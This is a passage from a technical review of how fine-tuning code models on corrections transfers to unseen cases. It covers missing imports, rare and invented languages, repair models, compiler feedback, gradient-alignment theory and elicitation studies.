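The models never saw the invented names, which is a problem for this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning trains only on the correct completion, so Erfanian and colleagues left the wrong ones out. Examples labelled "invented method" and "invented parameter" both consisted of real code with a gap and the developer's real text for the gap, and both came from the same pool of gaps. The label recorded which wrong answer a GPT model had written for that gap.

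The three sets may have differed slightly, because some gaps suit one kind of wrong answer better than another and the researchers discarded invalid ones. But they were close to three samples of one dataset, which would explain the nearly identical scores of 57.3%, 57.0% and 57.1%. If the models had learned three different lessons and transferred each to the other cases, the scores would probably have differed at least a little more.

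Erfanian and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained a model with ORPO, which uses both the correct and the wrong completion and makes the wrong one less likely. The model scored 62.4%, compared with 61.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The wrong completions therefore added very little, and most of the gain must have come from practice at filling gaps with correct code. DPO, another method that uses both completions, lowered the score to 24.2%, mainly because the model kept writing past the end of the gap.

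The wrong completions might still have been useful for choosing examples. Erfanian and colleagues had three other models judge whether each wrong completion was correct, then compared training sets of 5,000 gaps that differed in how often the judges mistook the wrong completions for correct ones. Training on the gaps with the least convincing wrong completions gave a Delulu score of 32.7%, compared with 37.7% for those with the most convincing. This suggests that some gaps teach more than others, but it doesn't show that a model learned about one kind of error from another.

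A better experiment would use ORPO with wrong completions of only one kind, such as invented methods, and then test on undefined variables. To isolate the effect of the wrong completions, it would also need a second model trained on the same gaps without them.

### What the import-only model learned

For the import examples, Erfanian and colleagues moved the gap from a library call to an existing import line, because imports belong at the top of the file. In the other three kinds, the gap stayed at the library call. In an early version, they had left it there for imports too, which put the import after the code that used it and spoiled the training examples.

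The import-only model did well on Delulu's import cases but badly on the others. It scored 25.5% overall. If it matched the fully trained model's 65.6% on imports, it must have scored about 9% to 14% on the other three kinds, where the untuned model scored between 41% and 48%. The import-only model filled one of 118 multi-line Python gaps correctly.

Erfanian and colleagues think the import-only model had learned to write something short that looks like an import, whatever the gap. This fits the multi-line result but not the result on one-line Python gaps, where the model scored 55.5%, the best of the four single-kind models. A model that wrote imports everywhere would have failed there. It seems more likely that the model had learned to write exactly one whole line. Import lines and one-line Python gaps are both whole lines, while library calls often begin in the middle of a line and multi-line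 gaps are longer. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but training on whole-line gaps that aren't imports would.

Either way, the model over-applied a feature that all its examples shared, and that feature was more the form of a completion than a particular import. A milder version appeared in the 3-billion-weight Qwen after training on all four kinds. Nearly all the training completions were short, and the model's score on multi-line Python gaps fell from 27.1% to 11.0%.

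The result is weak evidence on whether fixes for `json` would help with `csv`. Because the gap marks where an import belongs, the model doesn't have to notice that one is missing. Choosing the right package also depends partly on knowing which packages exist. Wrong imports fooled all three judges in 83.5% of cases, compared with about 50% for the other kinds, presumably because nothing in the file shows whether a package is real.

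### Learning where to stop

Exact match also gives a score of zero when a model fills the gap correctly and then adds another line. The correct completions in the training data all end where the gap ends, so fine-tuning teaches a model to stop there, which is unrelated to whether it invents names.

Erfanian and colleagues measured this by cutting each output to the number of lines in the correct answer before scoring it.

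| Model and test | Untuned | Untuned, after cutting | Tuned | Tuned, after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Delulu | 42.8 | 48.8 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 7B, Delulu imports only | 39.4 | 48.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 3B, Delulu | 45.7 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B, Delulu | 23.6 | 46.2 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 7B, blocks of code | 12.4 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

For the larger Qwen model, cutting extra lines reduces the gain on Delulu from 18.6 points to 13.0, so nearly a third of the gain came from stopping in time. For CodeLlama, the share was almost two-thirds. On blocks of code from another test, the tuned model seems to more than double its score, but after cutting it does worse than the untuned one. These figures underestimate the effect of stopping in time, because cutting whole lines doesn't remove extra text on the last line.

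Stopping can't explain everything, because a 13-point gain remains on Delulu and the import-only model scores 25.5% both with and without cutting. Anyone who uses exact match to test whether corrections transfer should still report the cut scores, or run the code where possible.

### Why smaller training sets made the model worse

Training on 5,000 examples of all four kinds lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Delulu from 42.9% to 18.7%. The score was 26.9% with 20,000 examples and 61.7% with 50,000, and it stayed there with 100,000. These figures don't support a rule about dataset size, so they don't show that fine-tuning would fail for a developer with a few hundred corrections.

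Erfanian and colleagues chose some sets of 5,000 gaps by how convincing the wrong answers were. Training on these sets gave scores of 32.7% to 37.7%, below the untuned model's score but about twice the 18.7% from another set of 5,000. The 3-billion-weight model instead improved, from 45.9% to 53.2%, with 20,000 examples. Something other than the number of examples must matter, such as which gaps the set contains or how much a short training run disrupts a particular model.

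Chance may also contribute to the drop. The paper reports little variation between repeated tests of the same model, but it doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Two or three more runs at 5,000 and 20,000 examples would show whether the drop is real.

The number of training examples doesn't explain the import-only result, however, because the other three single-kind models trained on just as many and scored more than twice as high.

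### Gains in C++ without C++ examples

The training set had no C++, yet the model's score on Delulu's C++ gaps rose from 27.2% to 67.2%. Learning when to stop explains little of this gain, because the untuned model reached only 32.0% after its output was cut. The score for TypeScript, also absent from the training set, rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. Erfanian and colleagues argue that an invented method looks much the same in any language. But the training set contained no invented methods, so it seems more likely that the model became better at filling gaps in general and could draw on the C++ it knew from pretraining.

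Erfanian and colleagues also trained models on 16,000 examples each, using different programming languages. The untuned model scored 25.4% on Python, compared with 1.9% for the model trained only on Python and 20.6% for one trained on five other languages. Both kinds of training therefore lowered the score, though the examples from other languages lowered it less. The researchers present the difference between the two trained models as transfer between languages, but it doesn't show that examples from other languages improved the model's Python.

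The C++ result is stronger because the comparison is with the untuned model. All the C++ scores are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests the test had only 125 gaps, but a rise of 40 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of gaps.

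## Programming languages with little training data

The gains in C++ were hard to interpret because the model had seen a lot of C++ in pretraining. A model working in a rare language still has general knowledge of programming but has seen few of that language's own rules. Its mistakes in syntax, imports and library names recur often enough to study, and if they stop after fine-tuning, pretraining is less likely to explain the improvement.

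*Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) compared six code models on the same 157 problems in six languages. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 44.5% of them in Python, 33.4% in Julia and about 15% in R and Racket. Some of the models' Julia programs called the function `push`, which exists in several common languages but is written `push!` in Julia. This is a clear error pattern because the same small change corrects every instance.

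The amount of training data doesn't fully explain how well models perform in a language. GitHub has more well-known R projects than Julia projects, yet all six models did better in Julia. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that R's use in statistics may have left the models poorly prepared for general programming problems.

### Form and problem-solving

A program in an unfamiliar language can fail because it breaks the language's rules, as with `push` or a missing import, or because it follows the rules but gives the wrong answer. In one R program from the same study, a function that should have returned an empty list returned a null value. A compiler or parser can catch many violations of the language's rules, but only tests or a careful reader will catch a wrong answer. A study that reports only how many programs compile can therefore make a model look much more capable than it is.

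### PyLang, an invented language

*Syntax Without Semantics* (Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) uses PyLang, a language invented to ensure that it was absent from pretraining. PyLang looks much like JavaScript, with curly braces and semicolons, but has no `for` loops, classes or standard library. Even turning the text "42" into a number takes a loop that converts one digit at a time.

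They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on PyLang solutions to 2,250 programming-contest problems, and separate copies on Python solutions to the same problems. The training data contained no faulty programs. The test had 352 other problems: 251 contest problems and 101 small utility tasks of a kind absent from the training data. The untuned models received PyLang's full specification in the prompt.

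| Model | PyLang syntax errors: untuned | PyLang syntax errors: tuned | PyLang solved: untuned | PyLang solved: tuned | Python solved: untuned | Python solved: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.6% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 38.6% | 52.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.2% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 47.2% | 54.0% | 63.6% |

Fine-tuning taught the models to write valid PyLang, but Python stayed ahead by 12 to 19 percentage points. Other training methods didn't close the gap:

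- Training the 32B model to describe an algorithm as well as write code brought PyLang to 50.6% and Python to 52.0%. The gap shrank mainly because Python did worse than under ordinary fine-tuning.
- DPO on pairs of passing and failing programs widened the gap for the 8B model to 22.1 points. GRPO, which rewards programs for the share of tests they pass, left it almost unchanged.
- Practice at filling gaps in programs cut the 32B model's syntax errors to 1.1% but raised its PyLang score by only 2.2 points.
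- JEPA, which trains a model to predict internal representations as well as text, changed the PyLang scores of the two smaller models by two points or less.

Part of the gap exists because PyLang is harder to write in. Its programs are three to five times as long as their Python equivalents, which leaves more room for mistakes. The 32B model's gap was 35.5 points on problems whose Python solutions rely heavily on built-in functions, and 13.0 points on those that hardly need them. The smaller figure is a better estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity. A second invented language with all of Python's functions under new names would give an even better estimate.

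### Which errors disappeared

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues examined the problems that each model solved in Python but not in PyLang. They used a language model to judge whether the model's Python and PyLang programs followed the same algorithm. Its judgments agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% of a sample of 50 pairs. For comparison, they included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted but not fine-tuned.

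| Model | Solved only in Python | Same algorithm in PyLang | Different algorithm | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 112 | 84 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B, tuned | 90 | 36 | 43 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 98 | 26 | 57 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B, tuned | 83 | 42 | 25 | 16 |

The errors that disappeared mostly came from habits carried over from other languages. PyLang doesn't allow `arr[i][j]`, the usual way to look up a value in a table. Using it caused 21 of Sonnet 4.5's failures and 61 of the older Sonnet 4's, but at most one in each tuned model. The tuned models had also almost stopped using keywords that PyLang lacks. Errors with the remainder operation remained, causing between 7 and 13 failures in each tuned model and 6 in each Sonnet model.

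The tuned models learned to avoid `arr[i][j]` in new programs from correct examples alone, so they did more than memorise 2,250 solutions. But they also seem to have memorised some code, since nearly every contest solution they wrote began with the same block of about 35 lines, which splits the input and converts its digits. Memorising that block works well because almost every contest problem needs it.

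Most of the remaining errors were in programs that ran but gave the wrong output. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models can identify the right algorithm but can't implement it reliably in an unfamiliar language. This fits Sonnet 4.5, which used the same algorithm in PyLang as in Python in three-quarters of its failures. It fits the two larger Qwen models less well, since they more often used a different one. The researchers suggest that these models switch approach when the code becomes difficult, because the two versions used the same algorithm 73% to 86% of the time when both were correct. But those are probably easier problems, many of which have one obvious solution.

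### When fine-tuning does worse than a prompt

Giagnorio and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a model on a rare language with explaining the language in the prompt. They fine-tuned five models on 37,592 R functions and 40,489 Racket functions. They compared the results with those from three kinds of prompt, which contained two translations from Python, translation rules, or two solved problems. The table shows the percentage of 161 problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over 50 runs.

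| Model | R: untuned | R: best prompt | R: fine-tuned | Racket: untuned | Racket: best prompt | Racket: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 29.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 20.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 30.2 | 38.3 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| Code Llama 7B | 13.9 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| Code Llama 13B | 15.2 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 22.3 |

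The best of the three prompts helped every model, though choosing it after seeing the results slightly overstates the benefit of prompting. Fine-tuning helped the smallest model in both languages and harmed the largest in both. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that 40,000 examples may be too few to usefully update the largest model's many weights.

Model size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the 32-billion-weight Qwen model gained 40 points on PyLang from only 2,250 examples. However, Qwen had almost no PyLang ability to lose, whereas the 33-billion-weight DeepSeek model already solved nearly a third of the R and Racket problems. The source of the training data may also matter. StarCoder, a 15-billion-weight model, had translated the functions from Python, so the DeepSeek model may have learned to imitate a weaker model's code.

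### About 400 repairs per language

The models in those experiments were trained on correct programs. In *Investigating the Transferability of Code Repair for Low-Resource Programming Languages*, Wong, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) instead used corrections of the model's own mistakes, and the number of corrections was closer to what a developer might collect. They chose Perl, Go and Swift as languages with little training data, and Python, JavaScript and Java as languages with a lot. Python makes up about 15% of the pretraining data of one code model they cite, and Perl makes up 0.1%.

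"Investigating the Transferability of Code Repair for Low-Resource Programming Languages" used LoRA to train a separate repair model for each language. The training data came from programs that a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama had got wrong, along with their error messages. GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation and a corrected program for each one. The study kept only the corrections that passed the tests, which left 354 to 459 training examples per language. "Transferability" in the title refers to passing repair skill from GPT-3.5 to the smaller model, so the study doesn't test whether training on Python repairs helps with Perl.

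The comparison system used the same Code Llama without fine-tuning, but GPT-3.5 explained each error during the test. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt and after four rounds of repair.

| Language | First attempt | Untuned model with GPT-3.5's explanations | Model tuned on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl | 22.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Go | 20.3 | 38.9 | 43.2 |
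| Swift | 17.5 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| Python | 34.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 34.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| Java | 30.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |

The tuned model did better in the three rarer languages, even though it had to write its own explanations, and the two systems were about equal in the common ones. Wong and colleagues think the untuned model didn't know the rarer languages well enough to act on good explanations. GPT-4 judged 91.1% of GPT-3.5's explanations for these languages to be good, but in the first round of repair only about one in ten of those led to a working program, compared with nearly one in five of the good explanations with the tuned model.

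The syntax error counts support the same conclusion. In Swift, the average number of errors fell from 81.0 to 37.4 with the tuned model and to 50.4 with the untuned one. In Python, it rose slightly with both models. Training on a few hundred repairs had evidently taught the model something about Swift that it could use in new programs. The effect was stronger on problems from the collection that had supplied the training examples, where Swift syntax errors fell from 60.4 to 11.0. Some of the learning may therefore have been specific to that kind of problem.

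### Verilog: repairs aimed at observed errors

Verilog is a language for describing computer chips. Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *CraftRTL*, fine-tuned the 15-billion-weight StarCoder2 on Verilog and noticed that its success on particular problems varied widely during training. Between two late versions of the model, nearly 15% of problems became much easier or much harder for it. When it failed a problem it had previously solved, the cause was usually a small slip. The researchers therefore had correct and faulty answers to the same problems, which they turned into corrections in three steps:

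1. A larger model, Nemotron-4 340B, compared the correct and faulty programs and wrote a report on the type of error and how to fix it. This produced 847 reports.
2. The researchers checked each report by having the model use it to fix the faulty program. Without a report, the model could fix only 13% of the errors.
3. The model introduced similar errors into unrelated open-source programs. Each training example gave a task, the faulty program and some hints, with the corrected program as the answer. This produced 2,736 examples, of which 1,406 remained after filtering.

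In one faulty program, the model joined several signals in the wrong order, putting two fixed bits at the front instead of the end. The training example based on it was a program that displayed the four bytes of a number in reverse order. Both errors put parts of a sequence of bits in the wrong place, but the fix for one would not correct the other.

The researchers added these repairs to 108,600 other Verilog examples and tested the model on writing new programs. VerilogEval has one set of task descriptions written by people and another written by GPT-3.5. The first two columns of results show the percentage of VerilogEval tasks solved at the first attempt. The last column shows the percentage solved at least once in five attempts on another test, RTLLM.

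| Repairs added to the training data | VerilogEval, machine descriptions | VerilogEval, human descriptions | RTLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| 1,406 targeted repairs | 81.9 | 68.0 | 65.8 |
| Repairs of random errors | 76.9 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| Targeted repairs without the check in step 2 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| About 7,800 targeted repairs | 82.2 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

The 1,406 repairs made up only 1.3% of the training data but raised scores by 3 to 8 points. Although they trained the model to repair code, they also helped it write code from scratch. Repairs of random errors lowered two of the three scores, so general practice at fixing code doesn't explain the gain. Using more than five times as many repairs of the same errors made little difference. Perhaps the model had already learned the patterns, though the remaining failures may simply have been harder.

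The main weakness is that Liu and colleagues took the error reports from the same three sets of problems they used for testing. They trained the model on different programs and filtered out overlaps with the tests, but they had chosen the corrections to target the model's known mistakes on the test problems. The result therefore supports transfer to new programs with known kinds of error, but provides little evidence about kinds that nobody had collected. They also don't report how often each kind of error occurred after training. A much better test would have been to remove all the repairs for one kind of error, such as faulty shift operations, and count those errors after training.

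### SLMFix: a small model that corrects larger ones

Developers can also leave the original model unchanged and train a second one to correct its output. In *SLMFix* (Fu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a validator checks each program for errors of form. If it finds any, a Qwen model with only 500 million parameters uses the error messages to rewrite the program.

Fu and colleagues picked 20 tasks for each of four languages. These included Lean and Ansible, a language for setting up computers. Five models attempted each task ten times, which supplied hundreds of programs to correct. The researchers then trained the small model by reinforcement learning. For a corrected program $p$, the reward was

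$$r = (1-r_{\text{pass}})\,v(p) + r_{\text{pass}}\,s(p),$$

where $v(p)$ is 1 if the validator accepts the program and 0 otherwise, $s(p)$ measures its similarity to a correct program, and $r_{\text{pass}}$ is the share of recent programs that the validator accepted, with a limit of 0.5 on its value. Training therefore concentrates on form at first and gives more weight to content as form improves. The next table shows the percentage of programs that passed the validator.

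| Model that wrote the programs | Ansible: original | Ansible: writer fine-tuned | Ansible: with SLMFix | Lean: original | Lean: writer fine-tuned | Lean: with SLMFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.0 | not tested | 92.5 | 84.4 | not tested | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 44.6 | not tested | 94.0 | 39.2 | not tested | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.6 | 73.8 | 96.9 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 75.5 |
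| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 59.4 | 47.5 | 95.8 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 42.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 45.3 | 82.9 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 10.8 | 80.3 |

The small model could correct form in the output of GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Coder, even though neither had supplied any of its training programs. The validator's messages helped it, as the linter's messages helped TFix. Ordinary fine-tuning of the larger models was much less dependable and sometimes lowered the pass rate.

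These figures measure only form. In Lean, for instance, the validator checked whether a program followed the grammar, not whether it proved the theorem. Some of the corrected Ansible programs passed because they did less. One task was to edit a file, update a list of software packages and install a download tool. The original program attempted all three, but the corrected one only edited the file. Another corrected program installed Docker, a tool for running software, but no longer started it.

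When the researchers trained a version only to satisfy the validator, its Ansible programs passed 99.0% of the time, but their similarity to the correct programs was 0.21. Training only on similarity raised that score to 0.40 but lowered the pass rate to 22.5%. Even with the combined reward, the Lean programs were less similar to the correct ones after SLMFix changed them than before, for all five models. On SQL, where the researchers could test the results, SLMFix raised the share of correct programs by at most 1.3 points. SLMFix is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to correct a program's form, but not that it can make the program work.

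### Idris: feedback without a change of weights

A model can also correct its errors without any training if it sees the compiler's messages and tries again. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026), GPT-5 attempted 56 exercises in Idris, a rare language with very strict rules about data types. At first it solved 22, whereas in Python it solved 45 of the 50 exercises that also exist in that language.

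The most common of its initial errors were undefined names, with 123 occurrences. Some of these came from incorrect imports. There were also 15 cases in which the compiler couldn't find an imported module. Li and Krishnamachari tried several kinds of help on the exercises that GPT-5 had failed:

| Help in the prompt | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| One or five rounds of failed tests | 27 |
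| A manual of GPT-5's common Idris errors | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Up to 20 rounds of compiler messages and failed tests | 54 |

For the difficult exercises, GPT-5 spent most of the rounds fixing compiler errors and needed few more rounds once the program compiled. This suggests that it could already solve most of the problems and mostly did not know how to write the solutions in Idris. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the most successful method also allowed by far the most attempts. A test with 20 fresh attempts and no feedback would show how much the error messages contributed. The exercises are also public, so GPT-5 may have seen some solutions in pretraining.

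These corrections did not change GPT-5's weights. A message about a missing import helps only while it is in the prompt, and GPT-5 can omit the same import on the next exercise. Fine-tuning takes more effort at the start, but its effects, useful or harmful, carry over to later tasks.

GPT-5 wrote the error manual by grouping its own mistakes into types and adding advice on avoiding them, then looked up the relevant passages for each exercise. Although the manual drew on errors from these same exercises, it helped much less than messages about the actual program. Sonnet 4.5's results in PyLang also suggest that general advice is less useful than specific material. It solved 16.5% of the problems with only the specification, 37.4% with a rule against `arr[i][j]`, and 58.0% with that rule and sample code for common operations.

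Li and Krishnamachari didn't fine-tune a model on the corrected Idris programs. A future study could train a model on the corrected programs from half the exercises, then count the errors in its first attempts at the other half. This would show how much of the compiler's feedback a model can retain.

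## Why a few corrections can change behaviour on unseen cases

Fine-tuning on a correction changes weights that the model uses for every program, so it nearly always changes the model's output on other cases at least slightly. The size and direction of that change depend on what the model's processing of the corrected case and the new case has in common.

### Gradient alignment

The gradient of a token's log-probability has one number per weight, which says how much the log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training on a correction moves the weights a short distance along the gradient of the correct token. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) studies how one such step changes the model's confidence in a different token. To a first approximation, the change is

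$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid s_o) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_o \mid s_o)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_u \mid s_u),$$

where $y_u$ is the trained token, $s_u$ the text before it, $y_o$ and $s_o$ the same for the other case, and $\eta$ the size of the step. The product is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. It is zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. For whole programs, the effects add up over all pairs of tokens.

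Suppose a model is trained on the `import` token that opens a corrected `json` program, and is then tested on a program that uses `csv` and should also open with `import`. If the model uses mostly the same weights to decide whether each program needs an import line, the gradients for the two tokens align and the `json` correction helps with `csv`. If it uses weights specific to `json`, the correction hardly affects `csv`.

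The formula resembles an influence function without the inverse Hessian, but it describes the effect of one training step rather than of removing an example after training. Swapping the two cases does not change the result, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves for its version of the formula. A step on a `csv` fix should therefore help `json` as much as an equal step on the `json` fix helps `csv`, at least at the start.

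*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) separates the effect into three factors, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x',x)\, \mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

The model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. $\mathcal{G}$ describes how the training example pushes those scores up or down, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the model's gradients are for the training prompt $x$ and the new prompt $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

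With the standard cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's current probability. The gradient is 0.98 for a token with probability 0.02 and 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9. A correction that the model would probably have written anyway therefore teaches it very little, about that case or any other.

The push also lowers the scores of all the other tokens. After `import`, the `json` correction raises the score of `json` and lowers that of `csv`. If the model's gradients for the two programs are similar at that point, the correction makes the model more likely to write an import line in the `csv` program but less likely to choose the right module.

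### An example with exact numbers

A small linear model shows how these effects add up over several corrections. Each correction has a shared feature of strength $a$, such as "this program uses a module it hasn't imported", and a private feature of strength $b$ that only that program has. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. An output of 1 means the model makes the correction fully, and 0 means it behaves as it did before training. All weights start at zero, and the target for every correction is 1.

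With one correction and $a=b=1$, any two weights that add to 1 fit the correction perfectly. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. This is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. An unseen program has the shared feature but not the private one, so the model outputs 0.5 for it.

With $n$ corrections, the solution adds up all the training examples, each multiplied by the same number $\alpha$. The shared weight is then $n\alpha a$ and each private weight is $\alpha b$. The output on a training case is $\alpha(na^2+b^2)$, which must equal 1, so $\alpha = 1/(na^2+b^2)$. The output on an unseen case is

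$$\frac{na^2}{na^2+b^2}.$$

| Corrections | Shared strength $a$ | Private strength $b$ | Output on corrected cases | Output on an unseen case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

One correction with a strong shared feature changes behaviour on unseen cases as much as nine corrections with a weak shared feature. For a single correction, the output on an unseen case equals the cosine of the angle between the correction's gradient and that case's gradient.

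A model can store individual fixes and learn the general pattern at the same time. If developers train on ten corrections with $a=b=1$, the model fits all ten exactly and each has a small private weight of its own. If they then retrain without one of the corrections, the output on that case falls only from 1 to 0.9, because the model still learns the pattern from the other nine.

The variety of the corrections also matters. Suppose each correction also has a feature for its module, and every feature has strength 1. After 12 `json` corrections, the output is 0.96 on a new `json` program but only 0.48 on a `csv` program, and more `json` corrections can never raise the `csv` output above 0.5. After 12 corrections, each for a different module, the output for a thirteenth module is 0.86. Misra and Mahowald's grammar models likewise learned more from varied examples than from repetitive ones.

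### Why "always add an import" fits just as well

If every training program needs an import, then "add an import when the program needs one" and "always add an import" both fit every example. The linear model ends up between the two rules. Suppose each of nine corrections has a feature that every program shares, a feature for needing an import and a private feature, all of strength 1. After training, the model outputs 0.95 on a new program that needs an import and 0.47 on one that doesn't, where the correct output is 0.

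Adding nine training programs that need no import, with a target of 0, lowers the weight on the feature that all programs share from 0.47 to 0.08, and the output on a new program that needs no import falls with it. The output on new programs that do need one falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. Training longer on the original nine corrections could not have produced this change. Erfanian and colleagues trained their import-only model on code gaps, also without such counterexamples, and it wrote completions in the form of its training data where they didn't belong.

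### Limits of the linear model

The linear model explains how a few corrections could transfer, but it can't predict how far they will. Nobody can determine $a$ and $b$ for a language model in advance, and the features may change during training. The gradient formula is accurate only for small steps. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, the similarity term stays nearly fixed in very wide networks trained with small steps, and Ren and Sutherland found a weaker pattern in language-model fine-tuning, where the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also describes the similarity term as fairly stable, while the push from each example changes as the model learns.

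A linear model's output rises smoothly, whereas a language model that always picks the most probable token may leave its answer unchanged when the corrected token's probability reaches 0.48, then switch to that token at 0.52. Common optimisers rescale the gradient, so they may not reach the minimum-norm solution, and developers usually stop training before the model fits every example exactly.

Most importantly, the example assumes that the language model already has the shared feature. The feature can be strong only if the model represents missing imports as one kind of problem, which it would have learned to do during pretraining.

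### Corrections that bring out an existing ability

Elicitation is training that brings out an ability acquired in pretraining rather than teaching a new one. It would explain why so few examples can be enough. BERT, for instance, flagged some unfamiliar verb errors after two examples per type. Fixing missing imports also looks like a good candidate for elicitation, since the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested usually supplied the missing line after receiving feedback.

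Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed a test that separates a missing ability from an unused one. It places the same error either in the user's message or in the answer that the model has begun to write. A model that corrects "1 + 1 is 3" when the user writes it, but carries on when the sentence is its own, evidently knows the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

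The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models. Tsui then used LoRA to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 5,306 worked solutions in which a reasoning model often doubts and revises its own steps. Over 98% of these solutions were not about mathematics, but all three test sets consisted of mathematical or similarly simple puzzles. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

| Test set | Own errors corrected: before | Own errors corrected: after | User's errors corrected: before | User's errors corrected: after | Blind spot: before | Blind spot: after |
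|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 82.9% | 8.8% |
| School maths | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 97.1% | 34.7% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% | 88.9% | 21.2% |

Part of the improvement in the first two rows is an artefact, because the tuned model became worse at correcting the user's errors, which by itself shrinks the blind spot. If that ability had stayed at its original level, the blind spots after tuning would have been about 22% and 44%, which is still a large improvement. The decline in correcting the user's errors also makes it unlikely that the model had simply become better at these questions.

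Two further experiments support elicitation more directly, because they did not change the model's weights. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot fell by 89.3% on average. Tsui also compared the model's internal activity for its own errors with its activity for a user's errors, and shifted the former towards the latter. On school maths problems, this raised the Llama model's correction of its own errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large shift in a random direction left it at 1.9%.

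The result is less encouraging for mistakes that models make on their own. Tsui's main test used inserted errors. When Tsui instead took errors that several small models had made and put them in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, which elicitation can't supply. The training also used more than 5,000 examples, and it taught a general habit of checking rather than how to correct any one error pattern.

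### Reinforcement learning on one example

In a more extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen maths model on a single problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). The model attempted the problem repeatedly, and training made answers that ended in the expected result more likely and the others less likely. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

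The model can't have learned much mathematics from the problem, because the untrained model could already solve it with high probability. Another problem that worked well on its own was similarly easy. The task is to find how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model could already do everything before that step with high probability, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

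Training on a problem from one area of maths also improved scores in others. Most of the problems the researchers tried raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points, but two that the model almost never solved raised it much less. One would expect this from elicitation, because this kind of training can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces some of the time.

Wang and colleagues also found that much of the gain required no information about right answers. When they trained the model only to vary its output more, without any reward, its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points when they trained it on the single problem that brought its score to 73.6%. For some problems, they attribute much of the improvement to the model learning to put its answers in the required format. A large rise after training on one example may therefore come mostly from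 better formatting, much as stopping in time accounted for part of the gains on code gaps.

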